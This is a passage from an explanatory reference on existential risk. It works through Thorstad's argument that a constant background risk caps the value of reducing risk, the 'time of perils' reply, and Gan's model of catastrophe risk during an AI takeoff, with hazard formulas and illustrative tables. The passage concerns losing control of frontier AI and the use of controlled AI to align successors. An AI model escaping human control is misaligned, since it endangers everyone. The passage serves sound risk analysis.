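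His challenge matters because of what a floor would do to the value of reducing risk today. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, describes the view that Thorstad is questioning, which starts from the idea that the future may be vastly valuable and that extinction would destroy all of it. Thorstad's reply uses a simple model. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each century has the same existential risk r. The expected value of the future is then

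V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by 1 − r, so the series adds up to

V = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries' value, 4v. If r is 1%, it is worth 99v.

Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f but leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything after it. The gain is therefore

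f × r × v/r = f × v.

The level of risk cancels out of the value of reducing it, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future humanity can expect. Even if people removed this century's risk entirely, they would gain only v, the value of one century. That is a lot by ordinary standards, but it isn't astronomical.

If the danger is limited to a time of perils, the result changes, because surviving this century gives humanity a chance to reach a much longer and safer future. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%. In these calculations, the risk stays at 20% a century for the rest of the dangerous period, then drops permanently. The figures are this reference's own, calculated using Thorstad's method.

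| Length of the dangerous period, including this century | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% a century | Later risk 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| Forever | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The gain is very large only if the danger falls soon and then stays extremely low. The 160v in the top row requires a 2,000-fold drop in risk after two centuries. Thorstad thinks such a specific claim needs much better support than a general hope that people will grow wiser or settle other planets.

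### How much do small probabilities count?

One reply is that the hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely. If there is a 1% chance of the best case in the table and otherwise the risk never falls, the expected gain is about 1.7v, or 17 times the gain if the risk were certain to stay constant. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has similarly argued that it takes extreme confidence to rule out high stakes. Shulman thinks it would be bizarre to be almost certain that humanity will never reach a safe and stable state.

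The answer depends partly on the prior, the probability one gives the hypothesis before looking at specific evidence. Thorstad can point out that the fall in risk would have to be steep, early and permanent. If each of these three conditions had a 10% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only 0.1%. Even that chance would add 0.16v to the expected gain, more than the 0.1v that comes from a constant risk.

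This is a good reply to anyone who is certain that the yearly risk will never fall close to zero. It is weaker if the case for reducing risk depends on probabilities of one in a billion. Nobody can estimate those reliably, and a tiny chance that a policy does enormous harm could outweigh a tiny chance that it does enormous good. These problems are less serious when the chance that the danger will end is 1% or 10%.

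But the reply is about what people should do, and it doesn't make the danger any more likely to end. Someone who gives the time of perils a 1% chance has a strong reason to work on reducing risk now, but is still 99% confident that the danger will last.

### What happens after the takeoff?

Some recent models of AI risk simply assume that the danger ends. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a "takeoff" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan takes the model's main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan calls these numbers a scenario, not estimates.

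The monthly hazard in the model is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the best AI and Ḟ is how fast it improves. The first term, h, is the state risk of having such an AI in the world. The second is the transition risk of building a stronger one. S is the accumulated knowledge from safety research, which reduces both.

Gan examines one policy in which the developer uses all its computing power for safety research for a year. It then follows its original path a year late, with all spare computing power still going to safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is only about 0.7 times as productive as Gan's central case assumes.

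Both the 75% and the 8% cover only the danger during the takeoff. Gan suggests that the danger might end with the takeoff because an AI that is still under control could help align its successors, acting as the standing defender discussed earlier. The other November paper, on racing developers, makes the same assumption.

The next table adds a constant yearly hazard after the takeoff. It counts the takeoff as well, and the added hazards are illustrative.

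| Yearly hazard after the takeoff | Full speed, risk after another 100 years | Safety research first, risk after another 100 years | Safety research first, risk after another 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 75% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 77% | 17% | 66% |
| 1% | 91% | 66% | Almost 100% |

A careful takeoff is better in every case over the first century. But with a careful takeoff and a later hazard of 0.1% a year, more than half of that century's danger comes after the takeoff. By Thorstad's reasoning, a constant later hazard also limits how many expected years a careful takeoff can add. Reducing the takeoff risk from 75% to 8% adds about 670 years if the later hazard is 0.1% a year, but only 67 if it is 1%.

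Gan does test versions in which state risk continues after the takeoff but decays as safety research goes on. At the central estimate of research productivity, this risk halves about every eight months, so its total stays finite. Counting it can change which policies look useful. A cap on the monthly hazard lowers the total chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points in the main scenario, but by 52 points when state risk continues in full after the takeoff. In each case, Gan rescales the hazards so that the total risk at full speed is still 75%.

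Without that rescaling, even the careful policy leaves substantial danger. At the end of its takeoff, the state hazard is about 2.5% a month. If that hazard continued, but ordinary safety research lowered it at the slower rate Gan assumes for this case, the further chance of catastrophe would be 34%. If safety research stopped making progress, the state hazard would stay at 2.5% a month, and a catastrophe would be more likely than not within two and a half years. So a low risk during the takeoff doesn't mean the world will be safe afterward, even on the model's own assumptions about how AI systems become dangerous.

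The model also leaves out proliferation, because it covers only the risk of losing control of frontier AI. This omission could matter a great deal for policy. In the paper on racing developers, Gan finds that if every developer published its capability research at once, the race would slow to the pace it would have under a common rule, because no developer could get ahead. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe under a common rule is 4%. But publication would also give those capabilities to people outside the leading companies. If their misuse created a hazard of 0.1% a year after the takeoff, it would add a 9.5% risk over the following century, more than twice the risk the model counts.
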